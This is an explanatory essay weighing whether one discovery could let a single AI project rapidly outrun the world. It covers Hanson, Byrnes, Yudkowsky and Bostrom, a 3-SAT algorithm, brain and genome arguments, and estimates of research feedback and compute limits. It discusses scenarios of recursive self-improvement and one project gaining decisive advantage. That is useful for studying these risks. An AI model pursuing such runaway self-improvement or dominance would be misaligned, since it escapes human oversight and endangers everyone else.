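These inventions would matter less if every task still needed its own AI system. In 2019 Hanson discussed a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to arrive as many separate services, each with a limited job. Hanson liked the idea and compared fears of one all-purpose AI to the Marxist prediction that a few giant firms would take over every industry.

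Two AI safety researchers disagreed with Drexler. Rohin Shah argued, based on recent machine learning, that a system trained on a whole task does better than one assembled from designed parts. Richard Ngo argued that if many services need similar faculties, building them once is more efficient. Hanson answered that even the best learning systems contain a lot of structure, and that larger ones would need more.

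Ngo's argument is partly about cost. Suppose a narrow system costs $20 million per task, while a general one costs $4 billion to build and $2 million to adapt to each task. The general system is cheaper if there are more than about 222 tasks. It would cost $4.2 billion for 100 tasks, compared with $2 billion for narrow systems, and $5 billion for 500 tasks, compared with $10 billion.

AI companies' advances have mostly been general, improving many abilities at once. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from further training alone. But Hanson was partly right about how AI systems are structured, since developers surround the model with tools, graders and separate software. The high initial cost of developing these systems also favours rich companies over the small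 project that most worries people who expect a sudden intelligence explosion.

### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

Computer science has a much purer example of a discovery that carries over to other problems. The logic problem 3-SAT is to determine whether n variables can each be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can always solve 3-SAT in about 2^(εn) steps.

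In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent is n multiplied by a fraction that eventually falls below any ε, but very slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction is 0.75 when n is 2^64, 0.31 when n is 2^1,024 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,048,576.

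The result carries over to many other problems because people can translate them into 3-SAT. Suppose you want to colour a map of n regions with three colours so that no neighbours match. Each region gets three variables, one each for red, green and blue. One condition per region requires at least one of its variables to be true. Three conditions per pair of neighbours rule out both being red, both green or both blue. Any solution gives you a valid colouring (if a region gets two colours, either works), so the map becomes a 3-SAT problem with 3n variables. The fraction still shrinks with three times as many variables, so the new algorithm also beats 2^(εn) for maps, whatever ε is.

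*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists other problems that benefit, including Independent Set, where the goal is to find a large group of points in a network with no links between them. But it reports no known suitable translation for several problems whose solution must form one connected piece. The natural way to express connectedness takes about n log n variables. With that many variables, the exponent in the new formula grows faster than n, which makes the method slower than trying every possible solution.

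Even in theory, the refutation changed less than it first seemed to. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that hundreds of other problems are hard, and a *WIRED* headline suggested that decades of work had become irrelevant. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these hardness results survive with slightly smaller exponents if an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990 is true. Under that hypothesis, which the new algorithms don't contradict, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. This would rule out an exponent of n^0.99, for example.

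The discovery has had no practical effect so far. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated how large a problem must be before the proven bound beats the best older methods. For a favourable kind of formula, with as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin's improvements reduced the figure from 2^33,858 conditions to about 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

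The algorithm turns the formula into a network of linked tables, rewrites the links as a sum of simpler pieces, merges groups of tables and repeats. Each round squares the number of tables but reduces the exponent only by a constant factor. If that factor is √2, ten rounds divide the exponent by 32 and turn 4 tables into 2^2,048. Majdoddin proves that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid can help with general 3-SAT problems that have fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, so a useful version would need a new idea.

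This discovery reached many problems immediately because computer scientists had spent decades working out how to translate one problem into another. Nobody has similar translations for turning a theory of intelligence into skill at engineering or persuasion. A practical algorithm for 3-SAT would be far more powerful, though. Anyone can write the search for a cipher's key as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough algorithm would come close to the general way of breaking codes that Hanson doubted in 2014.

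### How large and how sudden the jumps were

Broad discoveries in AI have been rarer than narrow ones, but common enough that we shouldn't expect to wait long for another. The transformer, the corrected scaling rules, and reasoning training all appeared between 2017 and 2024. Even if we count only two of them over the 14 years since 2012, that is one every seven years. If such discoveries arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more within ten years is about 76 percent. Premise 4 is therefore a poor reason to rule out a powerful general discovery about learning.

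Past discoveries give some reason to doubt that the next one will be overwhelming. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was equivalent to about a 77-fold increase in computing power at the scale of 2017, and that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. AI Impacts' method converts a gain into years of progress at the usual rate. If that rate is 4.1-fold a year, the transformer was a jump of about three years, reasoning training (a 10-fold gain) was a jump of about a year and eight months, and the corrected scaling rules were a jump of less than a year. A project with a thousandth of its rivals' computing power would need a 1,000-fold gain to match them, about 13 times what the transformer offered when it was new.

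Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, draws a more worrying lesson from the same history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the transformer have made it perhaps 10 times more efficient. This suggests to him that once people have the right basic idea, they quickly get close to the best it can do. He expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually, one that needs little computing power and doesn't depend on human training data. If he's right, it could become powerful without years of refinement.

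Byrnes says that he has no experience training language models and that the analogy isn't strong evidence either way. His scenario also depends on the new method needing little computing power, whereas the transformer's advantage grew as its users applied more. AlphaGo Zero is the nearest precedent for a method that needs no human data and improves within days, but it learned only Go.

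## Whether the brain shows that a simple method exists

Byrnes bases his prediction mainly on the brain. A person can learn law, tennis or number theory with an organ that didn't evolve for any of them, so at least one physical system has very general ability. If that ability comes from a compact method, somebody might discover the method and copy it, but reproducing the ability would take much more work if it comes from a large collection of parts that evolution adjusted over hundreds of millions of years.

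### From the cortex to one gaming computer

Byrnes set out the argument in 2025, starting with the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. He describes it as about 100 million copies of one small unit, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole sheet runs more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start.

For readers who doubt this, he also argues from the brain as a whole. Its design has to fit in the genome, where about 25,000 genes also have to specify hair follicles and everything else in the body. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design, without modification, to invent farming, science, computers and rocket ships, which have little to do with life on the African savannah.

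Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. There are dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but they contradict one another and have produced only toy simulations. He argues that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build a system that can see, talk, reason and found companies. He therefore regards the cortex as proof that an important learning method has yet to be discovered.

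He expects this method to need very little computing power, perhaps one gaming graphics card to run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. Training it from scratch might take a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. At 2025 prices, that would cost around $13,000, which tens of thousands of groups could afford.

Byrnes also guesses that once a brain-like method does anything impressive, superintelligence will be between zero and 30 person-years of research away. He compares it to AlphaZero, which started from random play but needed little extra work to get from skilled human play to far beyond it. Language models reach a useful level much more easily by imitating human text. A brain-like learner would not have that head start, so its developers would have solved most of the hard problems by the time anyone noticed it. In forum comments,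 he adds that somebody may have come up with the right approach ten or more years ago, since nobody has heard of most alternatives to language models.

Self-improvement hardly matters in Byrnes's scenario, because he thinks that by the time an AI is very good at AI research, it will be very good at everything else too. The foom he describes is therefore driven almost entirely by the discovery, and it depends on the discovery being as powerful as he thinks.

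### How uniform the cortex is

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed in 1978 that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation, partly because the areas look so similar under a microscope. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments on ferrets that Mriganka Sur and colleagues at MIT reported in 2000. Soon after the ferrets were born, the researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the pathway that normally carries sound. The hearing area developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual area do, and the ferrets treated light signals arriving through this pathway as something they saw. In people who have been blind since early childhood, the visual area helps with reading Braille, and magnetic pulses that disrupt it cause reading errors.

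But the areas of the cortex aren't identical. The main motor area has almost no distinct fourth layer, the layer where signals from the senses mostly arrive in other areas. In primates, the main visual area has roughly twice as many neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface as other areas do. The rewired ferrets also had less orderly visual maps than normal ferrets and saw less sharply. Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in "The Atoms of Neural Computation" (2014) that the cortex more likely combines a variety of elementary operations than repeats a single one.

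Hanson's view is compatible with a fairly uniform cortex. In *sciam blog article*, a mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Smigrodzki (2016) argued that the midbrain and the structures below it are "spaghetti-like" and hardwired in detail, while the cortex and parts of the basal ganglia, a group of deeper structures, probably run one algorithm. Hanson granted that some parts of the brain may be simple, but he holds that the rest can still contain vast complexity, even if it takes up little space. Byrnes himself says that the cortex works together with deeper structures, so copying the cortex alone might produce a learner with no drive to learn.

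The experiments support a flexible learning procedure with local variations better than they support thousands of separately designed modules. They don't show that the procedure is simple, because a complicated circuit can be repeated 100 million times. Chimpanzees and mice also have a layered cortex but don't do science, so a layered cortex apparently isn't enough without greater size, different motives, language or something else.

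### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 775 million bytes. Much of that is repetitive or has nothing to do with the brain. Mind Matters (2020) reports an estimate by Manuel Brenner, a physicist turned neuroscientist, that only 25 million bytes are available for the brain's design, compared with 10^15 connections in the adult neocortex.

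Storing even one bit for each connection would take 125 trillion bytes, five million times Brenner's estimate. Some counts of the connections are about ten times lower, but even those would require about 500,000 times the estimate. The genes therefore can't specify each connection, so they have to supply rules for growing and adjusting them, and much of the detail has to come from experience or chance. This is good evidence that the brain doesn't contain most of its knowledge at birth.

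Byrnes's limit of 25 million bytes is much weaker evidence for a simple core. At 40 bytes a line, it allows 625,000 lines of code, more than sixty times the 10,000 lines that Chollet has suggested might be enough for AGI. That is enough for 5,000 modules of 125 lines each, so Hanson's bundle of modules would fit, provided that the modules learn most of their content.

A computer program for the learning method could be much longer or much shorter than 25 million bytes. It could be longer because genes are instructions to a cell, and the cell's chemistry does much that no gene specifies, such as folding proteins into shape. That chemistry is like the interpreter for a programming language, and a description of it could be long. The program could be shorter because many of the brain's genes presumably serve to grow it and keep its cells alive, which a machine wouldn't need.

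Even a very short method might be hard to find. A commenter under *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a post prompted by the 2011 live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, describes a project to reproduce roughly what Windows, Office, a web browser and an email program do, using about 20,000 lines of code. This suggests that ordinary software is far longer than it has to be, which supports Byrnes's view. But those programmers could learn exactly what their code had to do by looking at existing software. Nobody has a comparable description of the steps the cortex carries out.

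The limit also applies to a chimpanzee, whose genome is about the same length as ours. According to Mind Matters, a tomato has 7,000 more genes than a person. Genome size can't explain why humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees or tomatoes.

### Brains simpler than brain cells

Hanson approaches the same question by comparing two ways of building a human-level machine. One is ordinary AI, in which programmers find algorithms that can replace everything useful a brain does. The other is brain emulation, in which researchers scan a brain and run a model of every cell. Emulation requires understanding only how cells take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out.

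In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that people who expect ordinary AI to arrive before brain emulation must think that a substitute for a whole brain can be simpler than a substitute for one of its cells. That could be true if the brain's evolved design is far more complicated than necessary and also depends on details of its cells that any model must include. Hanson thinks this unlikely, because evolution kept favoring versions of the design that used fewer resources. In the parts of the brain that people have managed to imitate, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, the function of the cells also looks pretty simple. He therefore bet that cells would be easier to model than brains.

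One of his readers, who had worked in a laboratory that simulated neural networks, had found instead that a network of crude neurons with a simple learning rule was much easier to model than the chemistry of one realistic neuron.

Ordinary AI is ahead of brain emulation so far. Hanson supported his bet partly by saying that artificial systems had done only a small range of the tasks people do. That is no longer true, and nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. But a trained language model isn't simple, however short the code that trains it. AI's success so far shows that developers can get broad ability from a fairly compact learning procedure without understanding the brain. This counts against both Hanson's bundle view and Byrnes's claim that the cortex contains a secret developers need.

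### Six million years of evolution

The human and chimpanzee lines separated six or seven million years ago. *Australopithecus* had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, *Homo erectus* about 900, and people today have about 1,350. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly two million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took a little less.

Yudkowsky bases his claim about cognitive reinvestment on this record. Because the second step didn't take ten times as long as the first, he infers that evolution hadn't hit steeply diminishing returns by the time humans evolved. Natural selection has no foresight and works by trial and error, so a designer who understands the problem might go further and much faster.

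A rough calculation suggests that few genetic changes may have been involved. At 25 years a generation, 6.5 million years is 260,000 generations. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane estimated in 1957 that natural selection could spread one new gene variant through a population about every 300 generations, which would allow fewer than 900. Many biologists think Haldane's limit is too strict, and not all of the changes affected the brain. Still, a few hundred changes would be too few to rebuild thousands of modules one by one, though they would amount to rather more than one insight.

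Yudkowsky's inference requires that selection pressure for intelligence did not rise steeply. Suppose that each step was ten times as hard as the last, but that selection for intelligence also became ten times as effective each time, because clever people increasingly had to compete with other clever people. The steps would then have taken equally long, and the fossil record would not show the diminishing returns. Larger populations could have had a similar effect, because they produce more mutations for selection to work on.

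The inference also relies on brain size as a sign of better thinking, but size doesn't show whether the brain's method changed. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly what you'd expect in any primate brain of that size. If human brains are mostly scaled-up primate brains, the fossil record is evidence that bigger brains help, as the AI industry has found with bigger models, but we can learn little from it about improvements to the learning method. Fossils also can't show how far intelligence could rise above the human level.

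### What culture can explain

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, but farming began only around 12,000 years ago and modern science about 400 years ago. The brain can't have changed much in the last few centuries. So a human brain may be necessary for building rockets, but it is not enough on its own, because people built none for more than 99 percent of the time they have existed.

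Hanson credits culture. People copy what works from one another, and each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers copied the local Yandruwandha people by eating a fern called nardoo, but they apparently left out steps that make it safe, and they starved despite eating plenty of it. Their brains were as good as anyone's, but they couldn't work out in a few weeks what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

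Henrich also cites a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees and to children aged about two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on questions of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from others. This suggests that evolution mainly made people better at learning from others. However, toddlers' brains are far from fully developed, and adults easily beat chimpanzees on the other tests too.

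Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, and Henrich describe societies as collective brains. On this account, most inventions come from luck, small improvements and new combinations of existing ideas, so a larger and better connected population invents more. In one of their experiments, students learned a difficult image-editing task and passed on advice to the next group, for ten rounds. Skill rose much further when each newcomer could learn from five predecessors than from only one. Culture can also explain why the brain grew. The more there is to learn from others, the more useful a large brain is. Selection for intelligence would therefore have become stronger as culture grew, and this possibility undermines Yudkowsky's inference.

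But culture depends on brains that can absorb it. Chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to farm or read, so some difference in the brain matters a great deal, even if it only affects how well each species learns from others. Byrnes points to deaf children in Nicaragua who had no sign language to copy and created one. He takes this as a sign that brains don't work by imitation, which is how he thinks language models work. The same case also supports Henrich's argument, because the language developed after schools brought the children together in the late 1970s and 1980s. Deaf children who grow up alone among hearing people invent gestures, but not a full language.

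If Henrich is right, copying the brain's method would give a small project something like one very capable newcomer, who still has to learn from everyone else. A machine could do much of that learning quickly by reading, as language models do. Byrnes would add that it could run as a million cooperating copies, forming a collective brain of their own. But those copies would need to learn things that nobody has written down, and outpacing the world's collective brain is a much larger task than matching one person.

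### Whether AI already uses the brain's method

Researchers may already have found most of what is useful in the cortex. Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Both the cortex and a language model seem to build up a large predictive model of the world. The main difference may be that language models have nothing like the deeper parts of the brain, which help to supply goals and drives. If so, what is missing might be something that can be added to a language model, and the companies with the best models would be well placed to add it.

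Several newer architectures, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, roughly match the transformer without clearly beating it. Critics of Byrnes take this to mean that the remaining gains come from scale. But all of these networks learn in much the same way, by predicting text, so they may share a limit that a different kind of learning would avoid.

Byrnes draws a similar lesson from nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better data for 8, more efficient code for 2.5 and better learning algorithms for only 5. These are rough guesses, which Byrnes chose so that their product would be 600, though he bases his view of the algorithms largely on experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.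 The small factor for algorithms fits his view that each approach soon nears its limit, but a sceptic could reply that researchers have searched hard for a better approach and found nothing much better.

The strongest evidence that the brain does something different is how little data it needs. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times as much text. The comparison overstates the child's efficiency, because the child also sees, touches and asks questions, may have inherited some useful expectations through evolution, and knows far fewer facts than the model. The gap is still large enough to make a much more efficient learning method plausible, but it doesn't show whether that method is one idea or many.

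### Why nobody has found it yet

A method that could run on a gaming computer would be worth trillions of dollars, and many clever people are looking for one. Byrnes admits that large, profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. He lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat that became popular in 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

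The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook an easy idea for a long time, but neither was worth much compared with AI, and few people were looking. The chain reaction was far more important, but it depended on nuclear physics, and physicists recognised the possibility within months of discovering fission. Byrnes replies that some missing piece of understanding may hold up AI in the same way. That could well be true, but in that case the discovery may need other discoveries first, and those would give competitors some warning.

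A new approach could still come fairly soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years has a t/(t + s) chance of lasting at least s more. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance that nothing equally revolutionary appears is 9/18 over the next nine years and 9/12 over the next three. That leaves a one in four chance of a successor within three years. For a change as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a one in four chance within about five years. The rule is crude, and it gives no reason to think that the next approach will lead to human-level AI.

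Alexander also expects the large companies to benefit most. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and he thinks most of that time went into scaling up. A company that already has the computers could apply them to a new method at once. This advantage would be smaller if Byrnes is right that the method needs little computing power, because the small group could also train a system within weeks. But the large company could still run many more copies of its system.

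### Language models after the results of 2026

Byrnes's argument depends on language models stalling, because otherwise they may reach superintelligence first or find the new method themselves. In 2025 he wrote that their power comes almost entirely from imitating human text, which gives them a "natural ceiling" at existing human knowledge. He said only that it was unclear to him how anyone would get much further, and admitted that he could be wrong.

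Results in mathematics have since gone well past that ceiling. In August 2026, OpenAI published results on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that each result cost under $2,000, but notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, writes that one of the ten was a question he had worked on for a couple of years in graduate school, and that it had led to some of his proudest work.

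That month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) still judged AI models to be "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate, followed three months later. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the Lean community has "full confidence" that it is correct.

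Byrnes had argued that the hypothesis might have an elegant proof that people hadn't found, just as intelligence might have a simple core. So far the analogy counts against his view. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans. Somebody may still find a short proof, but the first one was enormous, and it came from a person working with the kind of AI that Byrnes expected to stall.

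Byrnes had already moved to a narrower claim before these results. In a March post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) argues that language models are very good at using concepts from their training data but bad at inventing new ones and building on them. He imagines training a model on text with no trace of linear algebra, then giving it the textbooks. Each idea in the subject depends on earlier ones, as eigenvectors depend on matrices. A person would study for weeks, and their brain would change as they learned. The model's internal numbers stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the whole subject again for every token it produces, in a limited number of steps. He predicts that it would fail to answer hard questions that go beyond the books.

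Byrnes's critics in the comments reply that a model can write notes to itself, so later steps can start from conclusions it has already reached. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answers that such notes are like extra textbook pages, which a beginner still couldn't follow. Nobody had tried the experiment when he wrote. Its result would be more direct evidence about his claim than another solved problem, because a proof can be new without containing any new concepts.

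The evidence on whether AI can come up with new concepts is mixed. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said one AI-generated paper had "inadvertently highlighted" a closer connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit. He considered this a meaningful contribution beyond the problem the paper solved. It falls short of inventing linear algebra, but it's more than repeating what people already know. Alpöge's proof might also contain useful new ideas, but it's hard to tell until someone explains it.

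Byrnes also objects that these systems depend on Lean to check their proofs, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without it. He seems right that this limits how far the results apply to fields with no such checker, such as running a business. But parts of AI research have a checker too, because researchers can test a new learning method by training a small model and measuring how well it does, though a small test can mislead.

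He still holds to the larger prediction. A comment on Astral Codex Ten quotes his belief that nobody can turn the later training of language models into real continual learning, and in a July 2026 note he repeated that a brain-like AI wouldn't depend on data and computing power the way language models do. One critic answers that this may not matter, because AI research has many easy improvements left that models could make with the concepts they already have. If those improvements include a better learning method, the companies that run the most models would probably find it before a small group.

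## From a discovery to one project outrunning the world

Suppose Byrnes is right and a small team finds a much better way for machines to learn. To outrun the rest of the world, the team would need a very large gain from the discovery, because some rivals may have a thousand times its computing power. It would have to turn the idea into a working system quickly, and that system would have to find further improvements faster than they get harder to find. Rivals would also have to fail to copy the method or find it independently until it was too late to catch up. Hanson thinks a small project is very unlikely to manage all this, and most of his reasons would still apply if a theory of intelligence existed.

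### The blacksmith and the industrial age

In his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson discusses a graph from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which one system's ability rises past three marks. The first is the ability of a representative adult with today's tools. The second is the "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. The third is humanity's combined intellectual ability. The two human marks are flat lines, and Hanson takes this to mean that the project shares nothing and that everyone else's tools hardly improve during the climb.

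He asks how a small project could become better at inventing software than everyone else put together, when everyone else is already trying as hard as they can. Better software helps people write more software and design faster chips, but this feedback gives the project little advantage if it is nearly as strong outside the project. Secrecy would stop others from building on the project's work, but the project would also lose the revenue it needs to grow.

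Hanson expects superintelligence to develop as industry did, which took thousands of inventions and required thousands of people in thousands of places to use them. He compares the idea of one project outrunning the world to what someone in the year 1000 might have imagined after hearing that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. That person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry alone and using it to make the whole town submit.

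One commenter objects that big changes often come from a new way of looking at a problem, without new tools. The commenter cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who got doctors to wash their hands, and Malcom McLean, who reorganised shipping around the standard container. In Semmelweis's clinic in Vienna, the death rate among new mothers fell from about 18 percent in April 1847 to about 2 percent in June. Most other hospitals took decades to follow. Containers also took decades to spread, because they required new cranes and ships. So a new idea can work within weeks if one person controls everything it depends on. An AI company's data centre is more like the clinic than the world's ports, at least until the AI system needs something from outside.

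Hanson accepts brain emulation as one route to a sudden gain. An emulated brain that almost works isn't very useful, so the last small fix could make a huge difference. He treats this as a special case, but the same might be true of any design that does nothing impressive until all its parts are in place. Byrnes expects roughly this of a brain-like AI.

### Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's answers

In Bostrom's book, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the skilled effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). After the crossover, the system supplies most of that effort itself, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next one. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and faster if it falls. Bostrom thought recalcitrance could be low near the human level, for example if a single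 missing insight had been holding back a system that was otherwise ready.

He expected the gaps between rival projects to resemble those in earlier technology races. The Soviet Union, for example, tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. If an intelligence explosion takes days or weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the first project's explosion finishes before the second's starts.

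This doesn't fully answer Hanson, because the crossover compares the system with its own builders, not with the rest of the world. Suppose a project employs 100 of the 100,000 researchers in a field. At the crossover, its system does about as much work as those 100 people. It would have to become about 1,000 times more productive to match everyone else, who would also be improving.

Yudkowsky answers that the feedback is not equal, because only the machine can improve the researcher along with the tools. In his debate with Hanson, he also argued that AIs with different designs would find it hard to use each other's parts, so improvements would stay where they were made. Hanson had argued the opposite in his post "Shared AI Wins". Both were partly right. Developers don't usually move a skill from one company's language model to another's, but they copy methods constantly, and most of the leading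 models use similar designs.

Hanson also assumes a small project, but the leading AI companies are no longer small. A project with a thousandth of the world's resources for AI research has to use them 999 times as productively as everyone else to match their combined output. A company with a fifth of those resources has to be only four times as productive. It can also keep its best model for its own researchers, which makes the feedback stronger inside the company than outside. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against a secret team with a theory than against a company that already leads.

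### Why a jump is not an explosion

A discovery can greatly raise ability without changing how fast ability grows afterwards. Suppose a system's first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes either 0.7 or 1.3 times as long as the one before. Suppose also that a discovery at the start provides three doublings at once.

| | Each doubling takes 0.7 times as long | Each doubling takes 1.3 times as long |
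|---|---|---|
| First four doublings, without the discovery | 12, 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months | 12, 15.6, 20.3 and 26.4 months |
| Total time for the whole series | 40 months | No limit |
| Next doubling after the discovery | 4.1 months | 26.4 months |
| Next three doublings after the discovery | 9 months | 105 months |

In the first case, the formula puts infinitely many doublings into 40 months, so some physical limit would end the series earlier. The discovery brings the end forward by about 26 months, but the explosion would have happened without it. In the second case, the discovery looks more impressive when it is made, because it saves more work, almost 48 months. But it doesn't start an explosion, and the project's next doubling takes more than two years.

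These figures assume that the discovery uses up three doublings' worth of available ideas. It might instead open a new field with many easy improvements left. Suppose doubling ability also doubles the speed of research. A ratio of 1.3 then means each doubling takes 2.6 times as much work as the last. If the discovery makes the system eight times as able without making the remaining improvements any harder, the next doubling takes 12/8, or 1.5 months. The first five doublings after the discovery take under 14 months in total, although each is slower than the one before.

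This is probably the best case for a discovery-driven foom, because it works even with diminishing returns. The system becomes 256 times as able in a little over a year. But a foom in weeks would need a much larger discovery or a much faster start.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Researchers who study this usually estimate r, which is how many times software doubles in quality each time the total research effort spent on it doubles. If AI does all the research, and twice as good software means twice as much research per day, each doubling in quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At an r of 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is like a k of 1 in the nuclear pile. The ratio of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 2.1, and 1.3 to an r of about 0.73.

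In 2024, Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. The estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8, which would mean that progress fizzles out. Estimates for areas such as computer vision were mostly above 1 but very uncertain. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, is more optimistic about the feedback. Eth and Davidson conclude from such evidence in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. In a follow-up the same year, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

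If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. With a first doubling of 12 months, the whole series would take 110 months, so the explosion would hardly be noticeable for years. If the first doubling took one month, the series would take about nine. The starting speed matters as much as r, and it depends on how many AI researchers a company can run on the day they take over the research. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one at about 60 percent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 percent.

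All these estimates come from periods when people did the research, so they could be badly wrong for research done by machines. The range from 0.4 to 3.6 also includes both progress that soon fades and a very fast intelligence explosion.

### Computing power for experiments

Eth and Davidson examine two other obstacles. Training a new AI system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often takes expensive experiments.

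The first obstacle limits even the fast case in the table. After the discovery, the next three doublings would take 4.1, 2.9 and 2.0 months. If each one needed a three-month training run, the second would already fall behind this schedule. Eth and Davidson see possible ways around this. Training runs and experiments could keep getting faster as AI improves, since better algorithms have made both more efficient in the past. A company could also improve an existing model instead of starting again, as OpenAI did for 18 months with GPT-4o.

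Experiments may be the harder obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work besides the final training of released models. If AI gives a company ten times as much research labour but the company has no more chips, the speedup depends on how well labour can replace computing power, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how much research speeds up if labour and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed.

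| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in 2025 from about ten years of data on four AI companies. Their estimate was 2.58, as in the last row of the table, when they measured computing power in the ordinary way, but close to zero, as in the first row, when they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the best current models. The same data therefore support a runaway explosion or none at all, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, which suggests that they sometimes can't.

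Even an elasticity of 1 can change the outcome. If r is 1.2, each doubling of software then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times, because doubling the labour makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. But if every gain in software also reduces the compute that experiments need in the same proportion, the ratio returns to 0.89. The workaround that Eth and Davidson propose could therefore decide whether there is an explosion.

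### How much of the research AI already does

AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, already do some of the work of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how the company's researchers use them, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In March, agents working without human intervention completed 23 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 46 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. The mix of tasks also changed over this period, so some of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

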